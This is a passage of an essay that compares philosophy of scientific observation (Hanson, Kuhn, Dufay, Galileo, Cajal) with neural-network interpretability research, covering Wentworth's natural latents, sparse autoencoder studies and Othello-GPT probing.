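Twentieth-century philosophers found a similar problem in observation. Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, imagines the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who believes that the Sun circles the Earth, sees the Sun begin its daily circuit, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary Sun. Hanson argues that interpretation is part of what each man sees rather than a later step, because neither is aware of taking two steps. Similarly, a visitor to a laboratory has to learn physics before he can see what a physicist sees when looking at an X-ray tube. Hanson therefore calls seeing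 "theory-laden".

His view can still allow that a person without the concept sees something useful. He says that Tycho and Kepler might make identical drawings of the dawn, and that each could recognise the other's. He also accepts that scientists facing something unfamiliar often report only that a needle is swinging or that something looks green in a certain light, and he counts this as real observation, though not the typical kind. "Slots 3, 5 and 6 are full" is an observation of the same sort, and Green could make it on the first day.

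Thomas Kuhn took up the idea in 1962. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) quotes his claim that what a person sees depends on both what they look at and what earlier experience has taught them to see. The essay criticises Hanson's formulation as vague and says Kuhn did not make it more precise. Kuhn did, however, describe an experiment that makes the idea more definite. In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards for a fraction of a second and included some impossible ones, such as a red six of spades. At first people confidently identified these as ordinary cards. With longer exposures they hesitated and became confused, and most then suddenly saw what was wrong. After identifying two or three such cards, most had little trouble with the rest, but a few people never managed to identify them.

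The experiment supports the milder version of the recognition claim. Existing categories delayed recognition and, in a few cases, prevented it, but most people succeeded by looking longer. Their task was easy because they already knew "red" and "spade" and only had to combine them.

Karl Popper made a related point by telling his students in Vienna to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked him what he wanted them to observe. Popper argued that the instruction "Observe!" is absurd on its own because an observer needs an interest, a point of view or a problem. This is a serious argument against collecting data with no question in mind, such as dumping the contents of RAM and waiting for inspiration. But a problem is much easier to find than a concept. Green can wonder why the memory changes after a restart without having the concept of hashing.

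Philosophers have since become less worried about theory-laden observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) questions why it should be a problem, since a doctor can't use a number in a notebook without recognising it as a patient's temperature. If the assumptions behind the reading are correct, they do no harm. *Theory and Observation in the Philosophy of Science* goes further. It defends a distinction between theory and observation and judges the main arguments against it inconclusive.

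An experiment can sometimes expose wrong assumptions. The Stanford entry describes a dispute between the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson over whether silicon and certain other elements give off particles under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants reported seeing faint flashes on a screen, but Rutherford's did not. James Chadwick, Rutherford's colleague, visited Pettersson's laboratory and repeatedly set the apparatus so that no particles could reach the screen, without telling the assistants. They went on reporting flashes at nearly the same rate. Chadwick discovered this by removing the supposed cause of the flashes, and he did not need a new concept of matter to do so.

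It is harder to say whether a whole way of organising the data can fail a test. Lund explains in *Can Frames Solve the Problem of Theory-Laden Observation?* that Hanson distinguished statements about the overall pattern from statements about details within it. "The memory is a sorted list" is a pattern statement, and "35 will come after 20" is a detail statement that follows from it. Hanson thought that observation can test both kinds, though in different ways. Kuhn, at least early in his career, denied that pattern statements can be tested. If Kuhn was right, Green might keep adding exceptions to the sorted list forever. That seems unlikely with this table, because the exceptions would soon outnumber the cases that fit.

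### Experiments without a developed theory

In work published from the 1990s onward, the historian of science Friedrich Steinle described *exploratory experiments*, which researchers do when they have no developed theory to predict the result. They vary many conditions one after another, find out which matter, and look for stable rules. Often they also have to find new categories, because they can't state a rule in the old ones. They may not trust the concepts they have, but Steinle doesn't claim that they start with empty minds.

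One of his examples is Charles Dufay, who studied static electricity in Paris in the 1730s. Dufay knew that a rubbed glass tube attracts a piece of gold leaf and then, after touching it, repels it. He expected any other electrified object to repel the leaf too, but the leaf moved towards a piece of rubbed copal, a hard resin. He tested many more materials and found that they fell into two groups, one that behaved like glass and one that behaved like resin. Once electrified, materials in the same group repelled each other, and materials in different groups attracted each other. Dufay concluded that there were two kinds of electricity, a concept he did not have when he began.

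Dufay is a counterexample to the strong recognition claim, since he noticed a structure before he had the concept for it. He is a weaker counterexample to Benson-Tilsen, who could group him with Faraday as someone who worked close to his phenomenon. Each of Dufay's trials ended with a leaf moving one way or the other. These results would have been much harder to interpret if the two kinds of electricity had swapped places every day, as the slots do when the random seed changes.

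The comparison therefore depends on how directly interpretability researchers can observe what they study. When they switch off some of an image generator's neurons and the trees vanish from its pictures, the result is about as easy to interpret as Dufay's. A list of several thousand activations is harder to interpret, more like the RAM.

### The Moon and the nerve cell

Cases in which two people looked at the same thing and described it differently seem to test this question directly. Thomas Harriot, an English mathematician, drew the Moon through a telescope in July 1609, months before Galileo. He drew a ragged line between the bright and dark parts, with some shading, and gave no sign that he saw mountains. Galileo noticed small bright points on the dark side of that line and watched them grow over several hours until they joined the bright part. On Earth, the rising Sun lights mountain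 peaks before the plains, and he concluded that he was seeing the same thing on the Moon.

Galileo could calculate the height of the Moon's mountains only because he took the bright points he saw to be sunlit peaks. He took the Moon's radius to be 1,000 miles and estimated that some of the points were 100 miles from the edge of the lit region. A ray of sunlight that grazes the Moon at that edge and goes on to a peak 100 miles away forms one side of a right-angled triangle, so the peak is √(1000² + 100²) ≈ 1,005 miles from the Moon's centre. That makes it about five miles high, and Galileo cautiously wrote that it was more than four.

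Harriot's drawings from the summer of 1610, after Galileo had published, show craters. Harriot already knew what mountains and shadows were but had not thought of applying the idea to these marks, so the drawings don't show that he had to acquire the concept before he could see craters. His telescope also magnified only about six times in 1609, while Galileo's magnified about twenty, and Harriot had stronger ones by 1610. The art historian Samuel Edgerton credits Galileo's training in perspective and shading, which may well have helped, but we can't tell from the drawings how much was due to training and how much to better lenses.

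The second case lasted much longer. In 1873 Camillo Golgi published a silver stain that blackens only a few of the nerve cells in a slice of tissue but colours those almost completely. Golgi believed that the fibres of different cells merged into one continuous net. Santiago Ramón y Cajal took up the stain in 1887 and concluded that nerve cells are separate, with fibres that end close to their neighbours. They shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi used his lecture to attack Cajal's view.

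The slides alone couldn't settle the matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Cajal had to work out whether a fibre visible at one focal length connected to something visible only at another, or in another slice. The gap between two nerve cells is roughly a tenth as wide as the smallest detail a light microscope can show. So both men had to fill in what the image left out, and they used their theories to do it.

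Cajal, however, also had better pictures than Golgi. He stained the tissue twice to get a darker image, and he used embryos and very young animals, whose nerve fibres haven't yet grown the fatty coating that keeps out the stain. Shortly before him, other scientists had used different evidence to propose that nerve cells are separate. Golgi also had the concept of a cell. He understood his opponents' theory but rejected it until his death in 1926. Electron microscopes showed the gap between nerve cells in the 1950s.

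The electron microscope settled a dispute that Hanson uses as his opening example. One biologist sees a clot in a stained cell as an organ, the "Golgi body", and another sees it as a by-product of the staining. Hanson says that this isn't obviously a question for experiment, but the microscope showed that the organ was real.

The Moon and the nerve cell are evidence that people can overlook or misread a structure even when they have the concept for it, and that better instruments and preparations are one way to correct this. Neither example involves a structure for which nobody had a concept. Dufay's gold leaf is closer to Green's situation. So is the alien computer, but it is imaginary.

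### Objections to the premises

Researchers can choose a network's inputs and change its internal parts, which makes the image much less garbled than a stream of RAM readings. The eight-slot table illustrates how much difference this makes. Suppose an investigator who has never heard of hashing can store one key of her choice in an empty table, note the slot, empty the table, and try again. With a = 3, the keys 1 to 11 go into slots

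3, 6, 1, 1, 4, 7, 2, 2, 5, 0, 0

and from 12 onwards the sequence repeats. After a restart the sequence is different, but it still repeats after eleven keys. She has found something that remains constant across all the layouts, without having had the concept. She still doesn't know why anyone would scatter data like this. If she counts how many slots the program reads in larger and larger tables, she may notice that the number hardly grows, and that is most of the answer.

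Real hash functions have no such obvious period. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post argues that hash functions are designed to be so hard to invert that the parable may describe a maximally hard scientific problem. Benson-Tilsen answers that someone who knew what to look for could still recognise the hash table from the pattern of collisions and the moments when the table moves to a larger space. He adds that the parable would work just as well with a structure that nobody had designed to be obscure.

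The same commenter suggests using the computer's screen to trigger simple operations and then looking for matching activity in memory. Benson-Tilsen calls this a bad strategy. He compares it to studying how people parse sentences, which he finds interesting but far from the core of how minds work. Yet he says that his ban on using the computer normally is artificial, and that anyone who can use the keyboard should. He advises interacting with a system at the level of the concepts one wants to understand. People who experiment on a language model by talking to it already do some of this.

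Computer scientists have tried real versions of the task. In *Digging For Data Structures*, Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues built Laika, a program that finds the data structures in a snapshot of a computer's memory. Laika works because a typical memory holds many copies of a small number of templates. In *DDE*, Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos instead run the program being studied on an emulator and track how it uses memory, and they report much more accurate results than earlier methods. Their related paper, *Howard*, says that even the most advanced tools had been weak at recovering data structures from programs stripped of their symbol tables (lists of names used in debugging). Their own results were good enough to rebuild part of those tables.

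These tools count against the claim that memory is too garbled to use, and *DDE* suggests that it helps to observe the structure in use. They are weaker evidence that people can do without concepts, because the designers knew what a data structure was and built that knowledge into their tools. A template found by Laika also shows which bytes belong together but doesn't show the rule that puts key 35 in slot 6. The tools are best seen as evidence that a general concept can be enough to find particular structures nobody described in advance. The microprocessor study, however, shows that full access and standard analyses may still not be enough.

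The premise that the investigator doesn't know what to look for also seems too strong for networks. Green knows nothing about the computer's task, but researchers usually know what a network learned from and what its training rewarded. They can ask, for example, what would help the network predict the next word of a legal contract, and then look for that. People already have many concepts to try, and a researcher can build a probe for any concept she can illustrate with examples, such as cats, the case in *The Story So Far*.

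Benson-Tilsen accepts part of this. He expects people applying interpretability to real minds would get some easy results at first and then stall. To make further progress, they would have to discover new things about their own thinking and look for something similar in the artificial mind. Even that would stop working, he says, once the mind developed ideas that were new to humanity. Nobody can collect examples of a concept they don't have, so probes would be useless there.

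This problem is more serious when more of a network's categories are unfamiliar. A model trained on human writing is likely to use human categories because they help predict what people write next, so the objection is fairly convincing for much of what language models do. It is less convincing for a network trained on protein sequences or a future system that outperforms people at research. The objection also draws on Benson-Tilsen's fourth premise, because a researcher who asks what would help a network with its task is thinking about the problem the structure solves.

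Another commenter, who works on theories of the brain, disputes the idea that staying close to the data destroys good ideas. He points out that naturalists before Darwin lacked a good underlying theory but had concepts such as "species" and "life cycle", which left Darwin with fewer and deeper things to explain. He also describes trying to understand schizophrenia in 2021 and giving up after a day. When he tried again a year later with a better theory of the brain, the facts fitted the theory and helped him improve it. He repeated the process in 2023. The recognition claim would predict the 2021 failure, but the concept he needed developed gradually, and the data contributed to it. Vaintrob's reply, *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, makes a similar case from physics, where sloppy stopgap ideas have often been useful.

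The eight-slot table gives them some support. The idea that the key determines the slot predicted nothing when the investigator pooled data from many restarts, but it works at once within a single run, where the same key always starts from the same slot. An investigator who examined one run at a time would keep the idea and could discover the changing seed later. So whether an investigator who demands quick gains in prediction discards a partial concept depends a great deal on how they divide up the data.

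Benson-Tilsen's answer is mostly about speed. He says that most past science studied what was easiest to investigate, and he calls this "maybe the only strategy known to work", but he considers it too slow for understanding minds in time. He would keep existing knowledge, but he wants the share of effort spent on questioning basic assumptions and theorising from introspection to rise from perhaps 0% or 2% to 50% or 80%. This is a version of the priority claim, and it depends on forecasts about time that the alien computer example doesn't support.

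The recommendation to study one's own thinking also has difficulties. A commenter in another discussion objects that his brain lies to him at every opportunity, so he may misremember how he reached a conclusion. Benson-Tilsen replies, "So then it isn't easy. But it's feedback." He adds that introspection in his sense is much like constructing a rigorous philosophical argument, so anyone who thinks such arguments are possible can start there. His reply works better for logical questions, where another person can check each step, than for reports of what happened in someone's head.

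Even perfect introspection would reveal only how people solve a problem. The small network that learned modular addition used Fourier transforms, and a person who practised modular addition for years, watching every thought, would be very unlikely to discover that method. Studying the problem leads to the structure inside the network only if there are few good solutions, or if people and networks tend to arrive at the same ones. J-trees satisfy this condition because Benson-Tilsen stipulates that humans later invent them.

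Benson-Tilsen prefers theory, but he has sketched a study that would come closer to his concerns. In it, a mind has no explicit grasp of Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in) but spends its time on gambling games and other activities that encourage such reasoning. An investigator who can see only some of the internals has to notice this reasoning emerging in many places. He calls this "easy mode" if the investigator already understands Bayesian reasoning. A harder version would recruit investigators who don't, such as students who haven't yet studied probability. Half of them could examine the internals while the other half played the games, and the organisers could record which group worked out the rule first.

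## Which internal parts are the right units to study

The memory in the hash table example was already divided into slots, but a researcher studying a trained network has to decide what counts as a part. The parts could be single neurons, combinations of neurons, or pieces of the weights, and each choice gives the researcher different things to explain. Wentworth argues that interpretability researchers keep getting this wrong because they think they can choose the parts themselves.

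### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth introduces the idea in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) with an imaginary organisation. A manager assigns one team to make a big pile of rocks and another to test widgets, and has them consult each other only about things like office space. A widget tester then plans to clear away all the rocks. His plan fits his team's budget and needs no office space, so nobody tells the rock team. The manager can divide the project however he likes, but which divisions work depends on the project.

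Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers have repeatedly picked structures that were simple to measure and declared them the natural units for representing concepts. They have done this with neurons, directions in the space of activations (fixed combinations of neurons), and low-rank components of weight matrices (simple pieces that add up to the whole matrix). Training doesn't favour structures that are simple to measure, so many of these units turn out to be polysemantic, meaning that each stands for several unrelated concepts. Wentworth takes this as a sign that the units were badly chosen.

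Neurons can look polysemantic simply because individual neurons are the wrong units to study. Suppose a picture of a cat gives two neurons the activations (2, 1) and a picture of a car gives them (1, 2). Each neuron responds to both animals and vehicles, so each looks polysemantic. But if n₁ and n₂ are the two activations, the combination (2n₁ − n₂)/3 equals 1 for the cat and 0 for the car, and (2n₂ − n₁)/3 equals 0 for the cat and 1 for the car. A picture of both a cat and a car gives (3, 3), and both combinations equal 1.

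Now suppose the same two neurons also have to represent bridges, and a bridge gives (3, 3). A cat next to a car gives identical activations, so no combination of the two neurons can distinguish it from a bridge. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. It causes few errors if cats and cars rarely appear together. Here the polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons, and a better choice of directions would reduce it but not remove it.

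Wentworth accepts approximate units as long as they are "robustly approximate", meaning that they don't break down completely in some situation. Situations like the cat next to the car worry him because he wants people to be able to find a good target among an AI's own concepts and redirect the AI's search towards it. An AI that pursues a target hard is likely to end up wherever the approximation fails.

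Wentworth suspects that much of the world's apparent complexity comes from describing it in bad units. For example, somebody tries to represent a network as a decision tree, finds that the tree has to be enormous, and concludes that no human-interpretable model could work. Wentworth used to think, as many people do, that such failures are unavoidable because the world is endlessly complicated, but he changed his mind because of evidence from biology. Mutations can connect almost any of a cell's gene regulators to any other, yet the networks that evolved don't look random, and biologists have found a lot of understandable structure in them.

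Wentworth also points to concepts that stay reliable when someone tries to get around them. Suppose a secret signal takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a device leaks its square by radio. The correlation between the signal and the leak is exactly zero, because the positive and negative values cancel. An engineer who checked only the correlation would think the device was safe, but an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows that the signal was 0. *Mutual information* measures everything you can learn about one quantity from another, and here it is about 0.92 bits. If the engineer reduces it to zero, no eavesdropper, however clever, can learn anything about the signal from the radio output. Wentworth wants a definition of abstraction that is equally hard to get around.

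Wentworth concludes that the network and its training environment determine which units are right, and that researchers need a theory of abstraction to work out what those units are. The first claim alone doesn't establish the second, because researchers might be able to find the right units by experiment even though they can't choose them. He wants a theory because he thinks experiments mostly reveal a bad choice of units without supplying a better one, and sometimes don't even reveal it, because researchers aren't measuring what they think they are.

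He still wants researchers to study the system itself, though, and he warns that inexperienced theorists mostly go wrong by writing down ad hoc mathematical definitions. He and his colleague David Lorell test their ideas on toy systems such as simulated magnets. He disagrees with the observation-first view about how much researchers can learn from experiments before someone has the right theory.

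### Natural latents

Their main piece of theory so far is the *natural latent*. A latent is a quantity that an observer infers instead of measuring directly, such as the temperature of a gas inferred from the motion of its molecules. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* once an observer knows Λ, learning about one part reveals nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
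- *Redundancy:* an observer can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Both conditions can hold approximately. Redundancy holds approximately when an observer who has seen only one part has very little uncertainty left about Λ.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical introduction, gives the example of 1,000 flips of a biased coin, split into two halves of 500. Suppose the coin comes up heads with probability 0.7. The share of heads in each half estimates this bias with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02. The first half might contain 356 heads, for an estimate of 0.712, and the second 343, for an estimate of 0.686. Either half alone is enough to estimate the bias roughly, so redundancy holds approximately.

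Mediation holds exactly, because the first half of the flips doesn't help predict the second once the bias is known. Someone who doesn't know the bias and sees 356 heads in the first half will expect about 356 in the second, but someone who knows the bias is 0.7 will expect 350 whatever happened in the first half. The bias therefore captures everything the halves have in common and leaves out details that belong to only one half, such as the order of the flips.

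Not every system has a natural latent. If the parts are three single flips, the bias no longer qualifies, because nobody can estimate it from one flip. Nothing else qualifies either, because anything recoverable from one flip contains at most one bit, so it would have to be equivalent to the result of the first flip, which the other two flips don't determine.

The definition is supported by a theorem about two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the parts but may use completely different concepts. Bob can use any concept that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of working out her own concept from whichever one Bob uses exactly when hers is a natural latent.

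The coin example shows why. Bob's concept must contain whatever both halves reveal, since otherwise the halves would still be related after he took it into account. His concept must therefore contain the bias. For the other direction, suppose Bob uses the complete list of the first 500 flips as his concept. This satisfies mediation, because someone who knows the whole first half has nothing left to learn about it. Alice's concept must then be recoverable from the first half. Bob could have used the second half instead, so her concept must be recoverable from that too, which is the redundancy condition.

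Wentworth and Lorell also calculate how much precision the approximations lose. They take two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and ask whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with one bit for someone who has seen neither. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

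If the theorem applied to people and AI systems, they could in principle translate some of their concepts to each other even if they had nothing else in common. It would also explain why language works. People agree on what "dog" means even though they learned the word from different dogs, and only a handful of them.

### From coins to networks

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into parts. This matters because the theory is supposed to stop people from choosing their own divisions. The same coin has a natural latent if its flips are divided into halves, but not if the parts are three single flips. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a partial answer from a model of magnets on a grid. When neighbouring magnets strongly influence each other, most of them point the same way, and an observer can read this direction from any large enough patch.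 Many ways of cutting the grid into distant patches lead to the same latent, so the exact division doesn't matter much. Nobody has shown that the same is true of the things people have words for.

Ordinary objects also cause trouble for the redundancy condition. A reader commenting on the introduction points out that you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant, because that information is in how the atoms are arranged. One of the researchers agrees in reply that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions, and that a weaker version, which only requires an observer to recognise the dog with any one atom missing, isn't demanding enough. Something in between might work, such as being able to recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. But the obvious way to formalise this fails, because information can be spread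 over many parts so that it can be recovered from any 2% of them even though no single part reveals anything about it.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes two routes to a theory of abstraction. The *territory-first* route, which includes natural latents, is to look for properties of physical systems that make some summaries especially useful. The *mind-first* route, which he calls "much more wide open", is to start from trained networks and compare what they represent. Natural latents help to identify what information a predictor should keep, but they don't determine the format of that information. For example, we can know that temperature is a natural latent of a gas without knowing whether a network that predicts gases stores temperature in one neuron, along a direction in its activations, or in some form that nobody has thought of.

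*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a way to calculate an approximate natural latent that is provably not much worse than the best possible one. This removes some of the guesswork from looking for structure in the world, because if the calculated latent is poor, the researcher knows there isn't a much better one. But the calculation starts from the probabilities of what happens in a system, and it doesn't locate anything in a network's weights.

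Wentworth and Lorell have tried to apply the theory. In late 2023 and early 2024 they spent three to four months on an image editor meant to change natural latents inside an image generator, so that a user could, for instance, move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. It didn't work very well, and they now consider the project a major mistake, mainly because they learned so little from the failure. Wentworth had reported better results with a small network that draws handwritten digits, but he later said the real difference was his standard for success, since with the digits he was content to move anything in any natural way.

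As of the 2025 update, the theory has a rigorous result about when concepts translate between observers but no method for finding the right units in an actual network, so anyone studying a network now has to use another method.

### Sparse autoencoders and the search for canonical units

For several years the most popular alternative has been the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of units from the network's activations. Researchers don't have to specify in advance that there should be a unit for bridges, but they still decide how many units the dictionary has, that each unit is a direction, and how heavily to penalise using several at once. Many hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's "true features" despite these choices.

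Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is the only such set (unique), leaves nothing out (complete), and has members that don't break down into smaller ones (atomic). They trained eight sparse autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an old language model. They also used two existing autoencoders, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 items, for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model.

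Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries by moving items from a larger one into a smaller one and measuring how well the result reconstructed the network's activations. Some items improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which was then counted twice. The researchers could usually predict which would happen from *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles. In GPT-2, items with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to help. They increased the dictionary size from 768 to 12,288 items in four steps, and at each step the larger dictionary had information that the smaller one lacked.

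However, a bigger dictionary does more than add missing items. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the items of the first to see whether those items broke down further. An item for "Einstein" broke down into items that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The way sparse autoencoders are trained helps to explain this. Training minimises a loss of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λS

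where x is the original activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, S is a penalty for using many items, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six items can describe a blue square exactly with "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine items, one for each combination, needs only "blue square". If S counts the active items, the second description halves the penalty. If S adds up their strengths instead, as in another common version, and "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, the penalty falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way. A dictionary with enough room therefore has a reason to contain "blue square", even if the network itself keeps colour and shape apart.

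Leask and colleagues conclude that simply training larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce canonical units, and they aren't sure such units exist. They suggest trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

### Different seeds and random networks

People choose a sparse autoencoder's size for a reason, but the random seed that determines its starting weights is arbitrary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders that differed only in this seed. Each had 32,768 items and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order. They then paired the items across the two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity. Each item has one direction for detecting it and another for adding it back into the reconstruction, and Paulo and Belrose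 counted a pair as shared only if both directions gave the same match with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the items were shared. For a layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 items, 30% were shared. Training more copies increased the overlap only slowly. With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical dictionary's items still appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

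Some of the unshared items looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatically generated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well an explanation identifies the texts that activate an item. The item's closest match in the other dictionary responded to single characters or short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, though, items that appeared in more dictionaries had better explanations.

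The network was the same every time, so the disagreement came from the sparse autoencoders. Agreement fell as dictionaries got larger and rose with longer training. An older kind of sparse autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the active items, was more consistent than the newer "TopK" kind, which allows a fixed number of items to be active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries of the older kind had found that more than 90% of items were shared.

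A good explanation may not be strong evidence that an item belongs to the network, either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with transformers whose weights were random. The usual automatic scores did not distinguish the two. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words that go in. An item in it can therefore respond reliably to percent signs, and the explanation "percent signs" will then score well. So the 0.865 shows that the Supreme Court item tracks something in the text, but not whether Pythia learned to use it.

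Sparse autoencoders may not be much of an improvement by this measure. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, also from 2025, compares them with units already present in the network's layers.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each item was to reappear with a new seed, across several models, layers and types of sparse autoencoder. The stable items contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the network's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial features of the text. Losing 58% or 70% of the items from one seed to the next is therefore less serious than it seems.

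Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable items aren't just noise. Different seeds can find the same small region of activation space, or *subspace*, and divide it differently. For instance, let a, b, c and d be four directions at right angles to one another, and compare them with this set:

(a + b + c + d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2, (a − b − c + d)/2

These are also at right angles to each other and span the same four-dimensional space. But every direction in one set has a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 to every direction in the other, so by Paulo and Belrose's standard the two sets have no directions in common. If the data don't favour either set, training can produce either one, depending on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues showed, in a synthetic model where they knew the right answer, that sparse autoencoders can recover the correct subspace without recovering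 the individual features inside it.

### Whether a theory was missing

Wentworth partly anticipated these problems. In 2023, before they were well documented, he included directions in activation space in his list of convenient guesses. At the end of 2024 he described sparse features as a real pattern that is common in our environment but probably far from the only one that matters, which fits what Leask and colleagues then reported. But his warning was very general and gave no reason to expect "blue square" in particular, or to expect the newer kind of sparse autoencoder to be less consistent than the older one.

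Researchers found those problems by experiment, mostly by making simple changes such as using a new seed, a different dictionary size or a network with random weights. They didn't need a theory of abstraction, though some theory did help. Several researchers had predicted that the sparsity penalty would produce combined items like "blue square", but they did so by analyzing one tool's loss function, which is a much smaller job than explaining abstraction in general.

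Whether experiments can also fix the problems they expose is a harder question, and Wentworth doubts that they can. So far, experiments have suggested some fixes. Gerasimov and colleagues' results are a reason to keep the stable items and treat some of the others as a group. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends a related tool that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its items describe what the layer does to information as well as what information is there. Neither has produced a canonical set of units. There may be no such set, in which case no theory will find one, and Wentworth is wrong that it exists as well as about how to look for it.

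The two sides could test this more directly than they have. If a theorist could use natural latents to predict which items would reappear in a second sparse autoencoder, before anyone trained it with a new seed, that would be good evidence that the theory is useful. At present, the only way to find out which items reappear is to retrain.

### Objections to a general theory of abstraction

One objection is that an environment may determine what a system has to do without determining which parts do it. A commenter on *The Plan − 2023 Version* compares fish with dolphins. A fish's pectoral fin is a row of thin rays moved by muscles inside the body. A dolphin's flipper contains finger bones, because its ancestors walked on land. Both are for steering, and someone who knew everything about water could predict that swimming animals would have something to steer with, but not where its joints would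 be. If networks are similar, a theory of the environment might correctly predict that a network represents temperature without helping anyone find where. This is a problem mainly for the territory-first route, since someone on the mind-first route would examine the network itself.

Another objection is that some human concepts depend on human minds. A reader of the 2025 update suggests that "love" and "humour" may be natural for people but much less so for an AI with a different kind of mind. Another reader points out that "contamination" is bad by definition, so adding the right amount of salt to soup doesn't count as contaminating it. No one can tell from chemistry alone which substances are contaminants, because that depends on what people want.

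This objection is weaker than it looks for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote. Something like the concept of love would help a model predict love letters, whatever its architecture, just as temperature is useful in a model of gases. The model's concept may still be an outsider's, good enough for predicting letters but not for deciding what counts as love in a situation nobody has written about. That would be a serious problem for Wentworth, who wants to use such concepts as targets. The objection also applies more strongly to the image networks he prefers to study, since photographs show less of what people think and feel.

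Concepts may also be too varied for a single theory. One critic compares asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for useful technologies or a strong economy, where many separate ideas contribute and nobody expects one to cover everything. The same critic thinks that natural latents clarify a few toy cases but that most of the work remains. The critic admits that this is more an impression than an argument, but the example of dogs gives it some support. To treat dogs in general as a natural latent, *Natural Latents: The Concepts* has to use random groups of a thousand or more dogs as the parts, because a single dog might have three legs. Recognising one dog from its atoms requires a different condition, which nobody has yet stated.

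The reader who raised love and humour also accuses Wentworth of jumping from a few examples straight to a theory of abstraction. Francis Bacon warned against such leaps in the seventeenth century. He wanted investigators to generalise gradually from particular cases and reach the most general principles last. The reader had noticed, for instance, that the theory groups individual objects (a particular tree) with categories (trees), although linguists teach beginners to distinguish the two. The reader proposes studying particular words in great detail, then similar words, and generalising slowly.

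Bacon's warning applies to the claim that the concepts people and networks actually use are natural latents, because the evidence for that claim consists largely of examples about gases, coins, dice and magnets, along with a rather awkward account of dogs. The theorem is unaffected because Wentworth and Lorell proved it instead of inferring it from examples.

But researchers who start from observation can also generalize too soon. Some concluded from a few impressive early examples that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. They discovered the mistake within a couple of years, because anyone with the activations could check the claim by training another dictionary from a new random seed. Wentworth and Lorell built an image editor to give their own theory a similar test, but by their account they learned very little from it.

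## Small networks that different researchers explained differently

Wentworth worries that researchers impose their own categories on a network. This is easiest to check in a small network trained on a task that people already understand, because a researcher can test an explanation on most or all of the possible inputs. In work on a board game, addition on a clock face and card shuffling, researchers brought different concepts to the same network, or to very similar ones, and reached different explanations of how it worked.

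### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, without a board, the rules, or the colours of the discs, and had to predict a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

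Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up activations with fixed weights, got at least 20.4% of the squares wrong in every layer. On a copy of the network with random weights, they got only slightly more wrong, about 27%. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

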